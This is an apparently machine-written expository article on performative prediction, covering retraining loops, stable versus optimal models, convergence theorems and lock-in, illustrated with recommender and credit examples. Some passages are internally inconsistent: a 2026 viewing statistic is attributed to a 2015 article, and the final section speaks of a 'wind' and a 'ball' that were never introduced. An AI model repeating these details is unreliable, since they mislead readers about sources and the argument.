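# Multiple fixed points, path dependence and lock-in under repeated retraining

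## What happens when a model is retrained on data it has changed

A recommender system predicts which films, videos or songs a person will like and displays the likeliest ones most prominently. Its operator trains it on records of what people watched or listened to. Those records depend partly on the system itself, since people tend to choose the items it recommends, and some acquire a taste for them. When the operator trains a new version on newer records, that version learns tastes that the old version helped produce, and its recommendations shape the next batch of records.

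Machine learning researchers call a prediction performative when deploying it changes the data later used to evaluate and train the model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, contrast video recommendations, which tend to come true because prominent placement attracts viewers, with traffic forecasts, which tend to prove wrong because drivers crowd onto the road forecast to have light traffic. They trace the problem back to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would alter the economy it described. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the problem the mathematical form that most later work uses. In their opening example, a bank estimates that an applicant is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

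Recommendations on a large platform can influence a great deal of behaviour. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, estimate that recommendations drive about 80% of the 97 billion hours that people spent watching Netflix in the first half of 2026, although the percentage comes from a 2015 article. There is also direct evidence that retraining can carry a temporary change forward. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that raised the ranking of celebrity "sleep reminder" videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen group of users. The campaign was meant to reduce late-night viewing, but among treated users late-night viewing rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%. Positive effects on use persisted for several weeks after the platform withdrew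 the boost. Luo and colleagues favour the explanation that the boost revealed demand for celebrity content, which the recommender had been undersupplying, and that the recommender then updated on the new viewing data.

On that reading, the system discovered users' tastes without changing them. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, model the stronger case, in which recommendations shift people's opinions and the shifted opinions can influence later recommendations. The difference matters when judging whether the outcome is good, because a system that discovers a taste is approaching something that already existed. The mathematics below covers both cases, because it only requires that different deployed models lead to different data.

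### Stable models and optimal models

Let θ stand for a model, or more exactly for the list of numbers that specifies it, and let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss, a penalty for how badly the model does on an example z. Ordinary supervised learning assumes one fixed distribution from which the examples come. Performative prediction replaces it with a distribution map: a function D that gives, for each deployed model θ, the distribution D(θ) of the data that results from deploying it. How strongly the data respond is the sensitivity of the map, written ε. It is the smallest number for which

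W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε ‖θ − θ′‖

holds for every pair of models, where W is the earth mover's distance, the least amount of probability, weighted by how far it has to travel, that turns one distribution into the other. A sensitivity of zero brings back the ordinary case.

The basic version of the map has no memory. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), says that the environment reacts to every model as if it were the first one deployed. This is a strong simplification for human tastes, which carry over from one year to the next. But it isolates one possible source of history dependence, because if the final model still depends on the first one, the dependence must have come through the sequence of models.

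Retraining, or repeated risk minimization, then has a short formula:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ).

The operator deploys model θₜ, collects the data it produces, finds the model with the lowest average loss on those data, deploys that one, and starts again. This procedure does not account for the fact that the new model will change the data again.

A stable point is a model θ_S that has the lowest loss on the data D(θ_S) it produces, so retraining returns it unchanged. It is a fixed point of retraining, which economists would call an equilibrium. The performative optimum θ_O is the model with the lowest loss when each candidate θ is evaluated on the data D(θ) that it would itself produce. No stable point can have a lower loss than the optimum by this measure, but it can have a higher one, and retraining can move a model away from the optimum.

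Stability is also easier to check than optimality. An operator can test whether a deployed model is stable using only the data at hand, by fitting the best model to them and seeing whether it improves on the present one. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that optimality cannot be checked this way, because it depends on how every other model would have performed after its own deployment. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data collected there give the operator no reason to doubt the model, even though a better one may exist.

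A biased coin, from Perdomo and colleagues, makes the gap between the two concepts exact. A feature X takes the value +1 or −1. The outcome Y is 1 or 0, and the probability that it is 1 equals

1/2 + μX + εθX,

where μ, between 0 and 1/2, is the part of the bias that no model affects, and εθ is the part that the deployed model adds (ε is smaller than 1/2 − μ, which keeps the probability in range). The model predicts 1/2 + θX, and its loss is the squared error. In this example the sensitivity of the distribution map is exactly ε.

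Suppose model θₜ is in place. The best prediction under squared error is the true probability, so the next model is θₜ₊₁ = μ + εθₜ. Setting the two sides equal gives the only stable point, θ_S = μ/(1 − ε). For the optimum, θ has to vary in the prediction and in the coin at the same time. The expected loss then works out to

1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²,

and its minimum lies at θ_O = μ/(1 − 2ε). The two agree only when ε is zero.

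With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, the stable point is 0.25 and the optimum is one third. The optimal model is miscalibrated. For X = +1 it predicts 0.83, while the true probability once it is deployed is about 0.77. It still has the lower loss, 0.183 against 0.1875, because its exaggerated predictions push the coin further from an even toss, which makes the outcome easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two routes to a low loss here, learning the data as they are and steering them towards something more predictable. Retraining is designed to do only the first. An operator who deployed the optimum would see the miscalibration in the next batch of data, correct the model to about 0.267, and drift back to 0.25 over the following rounds. "Optimal" refers only to the operator's loss, so a recommender that steers its users into narrow, predictable habits could score very well.

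### Where the curve crosses the diagonal

If a single number describes the model, repeated retraining can be shown on a graph. A curve plots the model that retraining would produce, on the vertical axis, against the current model, on the horizontal axis. The two are equal along the diagonal, so every point where the curve meets the diagonal is a stable point. To follow the retraining, one moves vertically from the current model to the curve, horizontally to the diagonal, vertically to the curve again, and so on.

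A 1954 argument about election forecasts by the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon shows why there is usually at least one stable point. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present it as a drawing exercise in which the task is to join a point on the left edge of a square to a point on the right edge without lifting the pencil or touching the diagonal. This is impossible because a continuous curve that stays inside the square must meet the diagonal at least once. It may do so several times, and each such point is stable. The argument requires continuity, but Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, note that data respond in jumps wherever people act on a threshold, as when a physician treats every patient whose predicted risk exceeds some cut-off. A curve with a jump can pass from one side of the diagonal to the other without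 meeting it, in which case there is no stable point.

Whether retraining approaches a crossing depends on the slope s of the curve there. The curve is nearly straight close to the crossing, so a model a small distance d away will be about s times d away after one round and about sⁿ times d away after n rounds. If s is 0.5, a distance of 0.1 shrinks to 0.05 and then to 0.025, so the crossing is attracting. If s is 1.5, the same distance grows to 0.15 and then to 0.225, so the crossing is repelling. Self-defeating predictions, such as traffic forecasts, can produce a negative slope, which makes the model land on alternate sides of the crossing. Whatever its sign, a slope below one in size makes the crossing attracting, and a slope above one in size makes it repelling. If the size is exactly one, the slope alone does not determine whether retraining approaches the crossing.

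A "stable point" in the performative sense is one that retraining leaves unchanged, so even a repelling crossing counts as one. Retraining that started exactly there would stay there, but the slightest error in the data would push it away. In the coin example, the slope is ε, which is below one half, so retraining converges to the stable point from any starting point.

The coin's curve is a straight line, so it can cross the diagonal only once unless the two coincide. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyses a video platform whose curve is also a straight line. A video's expected watch time is a times its quality plus b times its predicted watch time, because the platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently. The quality term is the stable signal, which does not depend on the deployed model, and the prediction term is the feedback. Under refitting by plain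 least squares, the slope is b, so retraining settles from any starting point only when b is below one in size. For models with many parameters, a matrix replaces the slope, and the size of its largest eigenvalue replaces the size of b.

A curve that bends can cross the diagonal more than once. For example, a rising S-shaped curve might cross it at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and be flat at the outer two crossings and steep at the middle one. The outer crossings are then stable and attract nearby models, while the middle one repels them. An operator whose first model is 0.45 converges to 0.1, and one who starts at 0.55 converges to 0.9, even though both follow the same rule in the same population. The set of starting models that lead to a given stable point is its basin of attraction, and in this example the two basins meet at 0.5. *Attraction and Repulsion* (2001), a set of lecture notes on iterated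 maps, formally defines a starting point as belonging to the basin if, for any neighbourhood of the stable point, however small, the sequence eventually enters that neighbourhood and stays there.

Path dependence means that the final model depends on where retraining started or on early events. It requires at least two possible final models, but neither has to be better than the other. Lock-in, which is more troubling, means that retraining stays at a stable point, and returns to it after small disturbances, even though a better one exists. If the point at 0.9 has the lower loss, an operator at 0.1 is locked in, because the effect of any push that leaves the model below 0.5 will fade over the next few rounds. A brief push beyond 0.5 has a lasting effect, which physicists and economists call hysteresis. The distance to the edge of the basin therefore measures how large an intervention would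 have to be, at least if the map does not change.

### Policies, rewards and a recommender with two items

A recommender can also choose actions directly, without first predicting an outcome. Its rule for choosing is called a policy, and reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that fits policies to rewards. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) applies the same scheme to policies. The deployed policy changes its environment's rewards and transitions (the probabilities that one situation follows another). Retraining finds the policy with the highest total reward in the environment the last policy produced, using a discount factor to count later rewards for less. A policy is stable if it is the best one in the environment it produces, and optimal if it earns the most when each policy is evaluated in the environment that policy produces.

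A stable policy need not be optimal here either. In an example from Mandal and colleagues, a policy plays action a with probability θ and action b otherwise, and the rewards are 1/2 − εθ for a and 1/2 + εθ for b. Always playing b is stable and gives an average reward of 1/2 per round. Playing a with probability 1/4 gives 1/2 + ε/8, because occasionally using the worse action raises the reward of the better one. Retraining would not stay at this policy, because b has the higher reward in the resulting data and the next policy would always play b. Most work on the subject nevertheless aims at stable policies, which *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises as a suboptimal target.

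A recommender with only two items, A and B, is enough to show most of what is in dispute. Let p be the share of recommendations that go to A, so that B receives 1 − p. People like each item more the more they see of it, and the average reward per recommendation is

A: 0.5 + 0.3p

B: 0.6 + 0.3(1 − p).

The constants 0.5 and 0.6 are the stable signal, which favours B. The coefficient 0.3 is the strength of the feedback and is the same for both items. These figures are illustrative and are not evidence about any real platform.

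Retraining in this setting means that the operator measures the two rewards at the current share p, treats them as fixed facts about the items, and picks the new share q that maximizes

q(0.5 + 0.3p) + (1 − q)(0.6 + 0.3(1 − p)).

At an even split, for instance, A's reward is 0.65 and B's is 0.75, so a plain refit would give every recommendation to B. To take smaller steps, an operator can add a regularizer, a penalty of strength λ on extreme shares, so that the new share moves only part of the way. With or without the penalty, p is the old share and q is the new one, and the operator's calculation ignores that q will change the rewards as soon as it is deployed.

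Three bodies of work give different accounts of where such a loop leads. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining reaches the same stable point from every start if the data respond weakly enough to the model, and Hardt argues that suitable regularization can secure a similar result when they respond strongly. Dong, Zhang and Ratliff (2021), in *Approximate Regions of Attraction in Learning with Decision-Dependent Distributions*, study systems with several attracting points, where the initial model determines which one the loop reaches. The two-item recommender without a regularizer is such a system, with an equilibrium at each extreme. Farina and Perdomo look instead for a stable mixture, a random choice among several models such that no single model would do better on the data the mixture produces. For the recommender above, much of the disagreement is about whether two operators who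 start with different values of p and retrain in the same way for long enough will reach the same result.

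## The case that retraining forgets its starting point

Suppose that two operators run the two-item recommender. One starts by giving item A 90% of recommendations, the other by giving it 10%. Both subtract a penalty of (λ/2)(q − 1/2)² for uneven shares, with λ equal to 1. The new share that maximizes reward minus penalty is then

q = 0.6p + 0.1.

Starting from 0.90, the next three shares are 0.64, 0.48 and 0.39. Starting from 0.10, they are 0.16, 0.20 and 0.22. The gap between the two operators' shares shrinks by a factor of 0.6 per round, from 0.8 to less than 0.005 after ten rounds, and both approach 0.25. Someone who saw only the later data could not tell which operator had started from which share.

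The convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives general conditions under which retraining must behave like this.

### Why two runs merge

The theorem assumes that the loss is γ-strongly convex and β-smooth. Strong convexity means that, as the model varies, the loss curves upwards in every direction at least as sharply as a parabola with second derivative γ, so the average loss on any batch of data has a single lowest point. Smoothness means that the loss's gradient, the list of its slopes with respect to the model's parameters, changes by at most β per unit of change in either the model or the example. If the sensitivity ε is also below γ/β, retraining converges to the same stable point from every starting model.

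To see why, let G(θ) be the model that retraining produces when θ is deployed. By the definition of sensitivity, the data produced by two deployed models θ and θ′ are at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ apart. By smoothness, replacing one batch of data with the other therefore changes the average gradient at any fixed model by at most βε‖θ − θ′‖. Drusvyatskiy and Xiao (2020), in *Stochastic optimization with decision-dependent distributions*, state this step as a lemma and base their analysis of several training algorithms on it.

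Now look at the gradient at the model G(θ). On the data from θ it is zero, because G(θ) is the lowest point there. On the data from θ′ it can therefore be at most βε‖θ − θ′‖. Strong convexity ensures that a model at distance d from the lowest point has a gradient of at least γd, and the lowest point on the data from θ′ is G(θ′). Hence

γ ‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ βε ‖θ − θ′‖,

and dividing by γ gives

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ − θ′‖.

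This short version assumes that the lowest points lie inside the set of permitted models. Perdomo and colleagues handle lowest points on the boundary by replacing the zero-gradient condition with an inequality.

When εβ/γ is below one, retraining is a contraction, meaning that each round multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ, and n rounds multiply it by at most (εβ/γ)ⁿ. In the recommender above, if the data consist of the difference between the two rewards, ε is 0.6 and β and γ are both 1, so the bound equals the observed factor. Successive models in a single run also get closer by at least this factor each round, so the run converges to a limit, which is a stable point. There cannot be a second stable point, because retraining would leave both points where they are, and a contraction must reduce the distance between them.

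In their theorem, Perdomo and colleagues assume nothing about the number of stable points. The existence of a stable point, its uniqueness, and convergence to it from every start all follow from the one inequality, so path dependence is impossible when the theorem's conditions hold. Anyone who expects path dependence in a real system has to argue that at least one of those conditions fails there.

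Uniqueness alone does not guarantee convergence. In one of their examples, the outcome is always 1 + εθ and the loss is squared error, so retraining replaces θ with 1 + εθ. If ε is greater than one, there is exactly one stable point, at 1/(1 − ε), but from any other starting point θ diverges to plus or minus infinity.

That example also shows what goes wrong when only the limit on ε fails. Two other examples each drop a condition on the loss. For the case without strong convexity, suppose the loss is βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1 and an outcome y that always equals ε times the deployed model. The best model is −1 whenever the deployed one is positive and 1 whenever it is negative, so retraining alternates between the two forever, however small ε is. Because the loss is linear in θ, a tiny change in the data can move its minimum from one end of the range to the other. The two-item recommender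 without a penalty has the same weakness, since the operator's reward is linear in q. The penalty adds the missing curvature. For the case without smoothness, a strongly convex loss with a kink can make retraining alternate between 2 and −1/(2ε).

In these examples retraining oscillates or diverges instead of settling at one of several fixed points, so a violation of the condition is not in itself evidence of that kind of path dependence. Retraining can also converge when the condition is violated, because the counterexamples are worst cases. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank that repeatedly retrains a credit model while applicants adjust their features in response. Of the values of ε they tried, only 0.01 satisfied the theorem's condition, but retraining also converged within a few rounds for other small values. It diverged for large ones.

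Real operators also work with limited samples, and many update a model gradually instead of refitting it completely. For limited samples, Perdomo and colleagues prove that if ε is below γ/(2β) and each batch is large enough, retraining will very probably enter a small neighbourhood of the stable point and stay there. The required batch size can be impractically large, however, because it grows exponentially with the number of variables in each example. They also prove convergence for an operator who takes a single gradient step per round, under a stricter limit on ε. Drusvyatskiy and Xiao explain why gradual methods work. When the data respond weakly to the model, standard training algorithms behave as if they were learning from the fixed data of the stable point, plus an error that shrinks to zero in proportion to the model's distance from that point.

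### How far the stable point can be from the optimum

If every run ends in the same place, it matters whether that place is any good. Perdomo and colleagues prove a companion result for strongly convex losses that change by at most L_z per unit of change in the example. Every stable point θ_S and every performative optimum θ_O then satisfy

‖θ_O − θ_S‖ ≤ 2L_z ε/γ.

This bound requires neither smoothness nor ε below γ/β, and it holds even when there are several stable points or several optima.

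The proof compares the losses of θ_S and θ_O on the data that θ_S produces. Let d be the distance between the two models. θ_S is the best model on these data, so by strong convexity the loss of θ_O is higher by at least (γ/2)d². Evaluating θ_O on the data it produces instead can lower its loss by at most L_z εd. But θ_O is the optimum, so its loss on its own data is no higher than the loss of θ_S on its own data. The reduction must therefore be at least (γ/2)d². Hence (γ/2)d² is at most L_z εd, which gives the bound.

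Any two stable points are also at most 4L_z ε/γ apart, since both lie close to the same optimum. A weak response therefore limits how much it matters which stable point retraining reaches, even where the convergence theorem does not apply.

One objection is that the bound loosens in proportion to ε. People worry about path dependence mostly where the response is strong, and there the bound may be wider than the whole range of possible models and so exclude nothing. The corresponding bound on the difference in loss is 2L_z ε(L_θ + L_z ε)/γ, where L_θ limits how fast the loss changes with the model. This bound grows faster than in proportion to ε. Perdomo and colleagues also give a variant of the biased coin in which ε is below γ/β but the loss of each model on its own data is concave (it curves downwards), so its lowest value lies at an end of the permitted range.

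The bound also refers to the loss the operator minimizes, including any penalty. In the recommender above, the share of 0.25 yields an average reward of 0.7625 per recommendation. Recommending only B would yield 0.90, and recommending only A would yield 0.80. The penalty makes the result independent of the starting share, but the result earns less reward than either extreme. An operator who values variety for its own sake might accept the lower reward.

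The centre of the penalty matters too. For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, Perdomo and colleagues propose adding (α/2)‖θ − θ₀‖², where θ₀ is the initial model. If ε is below one, a suitable α makes retraining converge to a stable point whose loss exceeds the optimal loss by an amount of order √ε/(1 − ε). But this penalty keeps pulling the model back towards the place where it started. Take the straight-line loss again, with β = 1, ε = 0.25 and the value of α that they choose, which here is 2/3. Retraining then gives

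θₜ₊₁ = θ₀ − 0.375θₜ.

An operator who starts at 0.5 ends at about 0.36, and one who starts at −0.5 ends at about −0.36. Each loop has a unique stable point, as the theorem requires, but the points differ because the two operators are minimizing different losses. Centring the penalty on a common value, such as zero or an even split, removes this dependence on the starting point.

### The same argument for neural networks

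The loss of a neural network is not convex in its parameters, so the theorem does not cover most modern models. Distance between parameters is also a poor measure of how much two networks differ. Swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes the parameter vector but not the output for any input, so people who respond to the output cannot notice the difference.

Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, therefore measure distance between predictions. For two predictors f and f′, ‖f − f′‖² is the average squared difference between their outputs over a base population. This makes the convexity condition much easier to meet, because squared error is strongly convex in the prediction even when it is not convex in the parameters. They call the data ε-sensitive if the χ² divergence between the distributions that f and f′ produce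 is at most ε‖f − f′‖². This divergence squares the difference between the two probability densities at each example, divides by one of the densities, and sums over all examples. Two more constants enter: M, the largest possible gradient of the loss with respect to the prediction, and C, which limits how rare deployment can make any kind of example compared with the base population. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance between two predictors by at most

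√(Cε) M/γ.

If this is below one and the average of any two predictors in the class is also in the class, every run converges to the same stable predictor.

The χ² divergence is finite only if both models lead to the same range of possible examples, so a platform that stopped showing certain videos altogether would violate the assumption. Mofakhami and colleagues justify the assumption with an example in which the earth mover's distance would not suffice. In the example, the predictor depends on a single number u between 1 and 3, and retraining replaces u with 3.75/u. Retraining twice restores the original value, so a run that starts at 1.5 alternates between 1.5 and 2.5 forever, and one that starts at 1.6 alternates between 1.6 and about 2.34. The run keeps depending on its starting point however small the sensitivity is.

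Networks of a fixed size can fail the requirement about averages, because the average of two networks with six hidden units each may need twelve. The original conference paper did not separate classes that meet the requirement from classes that fail it. Mofakhami and colleagues later attached a correction, and the revised theorem includes a weaker result for classes that fail, restricted to squared error. In that result the factor is twice as large, and retraining is only guaranteed to reach a neighbourhood of the ideal stable predictor. The size of the neighbourhood is proportional to the network's error in approximating the best predictor. Two runs might still end at different predictors within it, so for actual networks the theorem establishes only approximate forgetting, though the approximation improves with larger networks.

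Mofakhami and colleagues tested this on credit data with a small network of six hidden units. In their simulation, applicants whom the model rejects redraw the features they can manipulate, and the probability of rejection is the model's score plus a constant. A large constant weakens the feedback by limiting the model's influence on who is rejected. The theory guarantees convergence when the constant exceeds about 0.67, and the runs at 0.7 and 0.9 did converge. However, the published curves track the loss from round to round, so they can show that a run settles, but not that runs from different starts settle on the same predictor.

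### Stable signals and strong feedback

So far the data have had to respond weakly compared with the curvature of the loss. In July 2026 Hardt showed that retraining can forget its start under feedback of any strength, provided that the response has a particular form. On his video platform, the average watch time of a video x is

a f*(x) + b fₜ(x),

where f* is quality, fₜ is the deployed prediction, and a and b are the strengths of signal and feedback, as before. The operator now refits by least squares with a ridge penalty, which adds δ times the squared prediction to the loss.

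The next model can be found one video at a time. If a video has average watch time m, the prediction v that minimizes (v − m)² + δv² is m/(1 + δ). Deployment may change how often each video appears in the data, but this does not affect the best prediction for any given video, so long as every video still gets some viewers. The update is therefore

fₜ₊₁ = (a f* + b fₜ)/(1 + δ).

If b differs from 1 + δ, it has exactly one fixed point,

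f_δ = a f*/(1 + δ − b),

and subtracting the fixed point from both sides shows that the distance to it is multiplied by b/(1 + δ) in each round. Retraining converges from every start exactly when b is smaller in size than 1 + δ. However strong the feedback, the operator can make δ large enough. Setting δ = 2b, for instance, keeps the factor below one half for any positive b. The fixed point is then a positive multiple of f*. The predicted watch times may be far too low or too high, but they rank the videos by quality.

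Hardt gives the example of a platform on which a click is 90% display ranking and 10% item quality. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, retraining converges even without a penalty, and the fixed point is 0.1f*/(1 − 0.9) = f*. The first model's influence falls by a tenth in each round, so it takes 22 rounds to fall to a tenth of its original size (0.9²² ≈ 0.098). Suppose that two videos have qualities of 6 and 4 minutes, but the first model predicts 4 and 6. Retraining puts them in the right order after seven rounds, and after 22 rounds the model predicts about 5.8 and 4.2. Those 22 rounds take five months if the operator retrains weekly and 22 years if it retrains yearly. A penalty of δ = 0.5 would reduce the wait to five rounds, but it would also shrink every prediction to a sixth of the true quality.

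This example adds little to the older theory. In a model with a single parameter, squared error has β equal to γ, so the theorem of Perdomo and colleagues already covers any feedback below one. Only the cases with b ≥ 1 are new. When a = 1 and b = 2, the only stable point without a penalty is −f*, which repels nearby models and ranks the videos in exactly the reverse order. A penalty of δ = 4 moves the stable point to f*/3, which attracts every start and ranks the videos correctly.

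Hardt also shows that three successive models are enough to work out b, and the operator can then calculate the stable point of the original loss without waiting for convergence. This restores the correct magnitudes when b is below one, but when b is above one, the conversion factor (1 + δ − b)/(1 − b) is negative, so the calculation brings back the reversed ranking. In that case, an operator who cares about quality would do better to keep the penalized model.

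If only the ranking matters, the operator can rescale the model after each round so that its root-mean-square prediction is one, which leaves the order of the videos unchanged. Writing zₜ for the rescaled model, the next fit is a f* + b zₜ, which the operator rescales again before deploying it. With a = 1, b = 2 and a first model f₀ unrelated to quality, the angle between the model and f* falls from 90 degrees to 63, 43 and 29 in the first three rounds, and eventually to zero. Without rescaling, the third model would be 7f* + 8f₀. The ratio of the two coefficients would approach one in later rounds, so the angle would approach 45 degrees and the first model would permanently affect the ranking. Rescaling prevents this by keeping the inherited part at a fixed size, so the signal added in each round does not shrink relative to it.

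If φₜ is the angle after t rounds, Hardt proves that

tan(φₜ/2) ≤ (b/(a + b))ᵗ tan(φ₀/2)

for any positive a, any b of zero or more, and any start except −f*. From that start, if b is greater than a, the next fit still points backwards, and rescaling returns exactly the same model. The reversed ranking is thus a second stable point, but a repelling one. Speed is a more practical concern. With feedback a hundred times as strong as the signal, the bound takes 232 rounds to fall to a tenth of its initial value. Over so many rounds, few platforms would keep the same users, videos and ranking rules.

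### What the stable-signal results assume

Hardt's central assumption is that the response is affine, meaning that the best prediction on the new data equals a fixed part plus a linear function of the deployed predictions. This only has to hold on the right scale, so it allows some curved responses. Suppose that the probability of a click is an S-shaped function of a f* + bh, where h is the model's score. The log-odds of a click (the logarithm of its odds) are then affine in h, even though the probability is not. Logistic regression fits log-odds, so each refit gives exactly a f* + bh. Hardt extends this to choices among several classes and to other response curves, provided no two scores give the same probability and the operator uses a loss that matches the curve.

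An operator who does not know the curve may well choose a loss that does not match it. The update is then nonlinear and may have more than one fixed point. The formula for the ridge penalty is also specific to squared error. Adding the same penalty to logistic regression would itself make the update nonlinear, so the results for S-shaped responses do not automatically extend to feedback that only a penalty can control.

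The claim about rankings depends on the feedback being equally strong for all items. If b varies from video to video, the result of retraining still doesn't depend on its starting point as long as the largest b stays below 1 + δ, but the final ranking may not follow quality. With a = 0.1 and no penalty, a video of quality 5 and feedback 0.9 settles at a prediction of 5, while one of quality 4 and feedback 0.95 settles at 8. A penalty of δ = 1 lowers these predictions to about 0.45 and 0.38, which restores the right order because a large penalty makes small differences in feedback matter less.

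Rescaling has a similar limit. The proof requires that no pattern of predictions unrelated to quality receives feedback stronger than a plus the feedback on quality. This condition fails if, for example, a is 0.1, the feedback on quality is 0.9, and an unrelated trait such as sensationalism receives feedback of 1.2. Near f*, each round then multiplies the angle by about 1.2, so the model moves away from the ranking by quality. It settles about 70 degrees away, leaning towards sensational videos if the first model leaned slightly that way and against them if it leaned the other way. The outcome therefore depends on the first model, even though the response is still affine and the stable signal is still present.

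Hardt proves that two runs merge even if the signal and the feedback both change from round to round, provided that the feedback stays below 1 + δ by a fixed margin. There may then be no resting point, but both runs come to follow the same path. He applies related reasoning to language models trained partly on their own output, with fresh data as the stable signal.

But this argument requires that the signal not depend on which models the operator deployed earlier. The proof subtracts one run from the other, and the signal cancels because both runs share it. If early recommendations give people lasting tastes, two operators with different histories no longer receive the same signal, and the difference does not cancel. On the platform with 10% quality and 90% ranking, suppose an early model permanently raises the intrinsic appeal of a video by one minute. The prediction for that video will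 end up one minute higher, however long the retraining continues.

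## The case that retraining can settle in several places

If early recommendations change what people like, two operators with different histories may each reach a model that fits its own users well. The convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues rules this out by requiring that people respond weakly and smoothly to the model. Farina and Perdomo call that requirement "patently false in practice", mainly because people often act on thresholds. They also mention social media, where forecasts of people's preferences shape those preferences.

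A failed condition need not produce a second stable point, so the case for several stable points needs a separate argument. That argument starts from predictions that help bring about the outcomes they forecast. If a high forecast raises the outcome and a low forecast lowers it, either forecast may turn out to be right.

If two stable points both attract nearby models, there must be a stable point between them that does not, as in the S-shaped example. A continuous curve passes from above the diagonal to below it at each attracting point, so it must cross back above the diagonal somewhere between them, and its slope at that crossing is one or more.

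### A model that its own data confirm

In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) compare stable models to echo chambers, because a model that does well on the data it produces won't necessarily do well on other data. They prove that a stable model can be the worst of all the permitted models, by an arbitrarily large margin, even if the loss is strongly convex.

In their example, the model θ is a number between −10 and 10, every data point z equals 0.75θ, and the loss is −θz + θ²/2. For given data, the best model is θ = z, so retraining multiplies the model by 0.75 each round and converges to zero from every starting point. But a model's loss on the data it produces is −0.25θ², which is highest at zero.

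An operator who starts at 10 has a loss of −25. Refitting to the current data gives a model of 7.5, which would have a loss of about −28.1 on those data. Once the operator deploys it, the data move to 5.6 and the loss becomes −14.1. The same thing happens in every later round: the refitted model improves the loss on the current data, but deploying it makes the loss worse. Retraining eventually settles at zero, the worst model in the range. The convergence theorem applies here, since the sensitivity is 0.75 and γ and β are both 1. The bound on the distance between the stable point and the optimum also applies, but it is 15, so it excludes no permitted model, as all of them are within 10 of zero.

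This loop has a single stable point, so the starting model does not affect where retraining settles. The starting model can matter when the data respond more strongly. If every data point equals 1.5θ, each refit multiplies the model by 1.5 until it reaches an end of the range. An operator who starts at 1 ends at 10, and one who starts at −1 ends at −10. Both ends are stable. Zero is also a fixed point, but retraining moves nearby models away from it. The two outcomes are equally good and no other model beats them, so there is path dependence without lock-in.

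Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, calculate an exact shortfall for a forecast θ under squared error. Deploying the forecast adds μθ to the average outcome and σθ to the spread of outcomes around that average. If only the average responds, so that σ is zero, the stable forecast is also the optimal one. Otherwise its loss exceeds the optimal loss by a factor of

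σ²/(1 − μ)²

times the optimal loss. Suppose that without any forecast the outcome would average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that μ and σ are both 0.5. The stable forecast is 2 and the optimal one is 0.5, with half the loss. A refit matches the forecast to the average outcome, and it takes no account of the fact that a high forecast also makes outcomes more erratic. Kabra and Patel show that a ridge penalty of exactly the right strength (1.5 in this example) moves the stable point to the optimum, but the operator would need to know the parameters of the response to choose it.

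Feedback also magnifies sampling error. When only the average outcome responds and each round uses a fixed number N of examples, retraining never settles completely. In the long run, its mean squared distance from the stable point is the variance of the outcome divided by N(1 − μ²). With 100 examples per round and a standard deviation of 1, the typical distance is 0.1 without feedback (μ = 0) and 0.23 when μ is 0.9. Where there are several basins, variation of this size could move retraining into another basin if the stable point lies close to the edge of its own.

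A strongly convex loss does not guarantee a single stable point, although Kabra and Patel remark in passing that it does. Strong convexity makes the best model on any one batch of data unique, but different models produce different batches, and each of several models can be the best one for the data it produces. The coin example that Dong and colleagues use has a strongly convex loss and three stable points.

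### Retraining as disturbed descent

Dong and colleagues ask which starting models lead to which outcome. They compare an operator who retrains by small gradient steps, instead of complete refits, with a hypothetical one who knows how the data will respond.

The comparison uses the performative risk PR(θ), which is the average loss of model θ on the data that θ itself produces. Changing θ changes both how well the model fits the data and the data itself. The gradient of PR is therefore a sum u + v, where u is the slope with the data held fixed and v is the slope due only to the change in the data. The imaginary operator moves in the direction −(u + v), which is the direction of steepest descent on PR. The actual operator uses only u and moves in the direction −u, which equals −(u + v) + v. Retraining is thus a descent on the performative risk with a disturbance v added at every step.

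Without the wind, the ball would come to rest in whichever valley it started in. Dong and colleagues give two conditions under which it still reaches the bottom of that valley, θ*. The first limits the strength of the wind. Let d be the distance from θ*, and suppose that within a radius r

c₁d² ≤ PR(θ) − PR(θ*) ≤ c₂d²,

c₃d ≤ ‖u + v‖ ≤ c₄d,

‖v‖ ≤ kd, with k below c₃²/c₄.

The first line means that the valley is shaped roughly like a bowl, the second that its slope grows roughly in proportion to the distance from the bottom, and the third that the disturbance fades towards the bottom. The theorem then shows that retraining converges to θ* from every start within r√(c₁/c₂) of it, and that the distance to θ* shrinks exponentially.

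The proof follows the performative risk along the run. The risk changes at the rate −‖u + v‖² + (u + v)·v. The first term is at most −c₃²d² and the second is at most c₄kd², so the limit on k makes the total negative. The proof must also show that the run stays inside the radius where the three lines hold. At the start, the risk exceeds its minimum by at most c₂ · (c₁r²/c₂) = c₁r². At the edge of the radius, the excess is at least c₁r², so a run whose risk keeps falling can't reach the edge. A more general version allows a disturbance that does not vanish at the minimum. Retraining then enters a neighbourhood of θ* and stays there, and a stronger remaining disturbance makes the neighbourhood larger.

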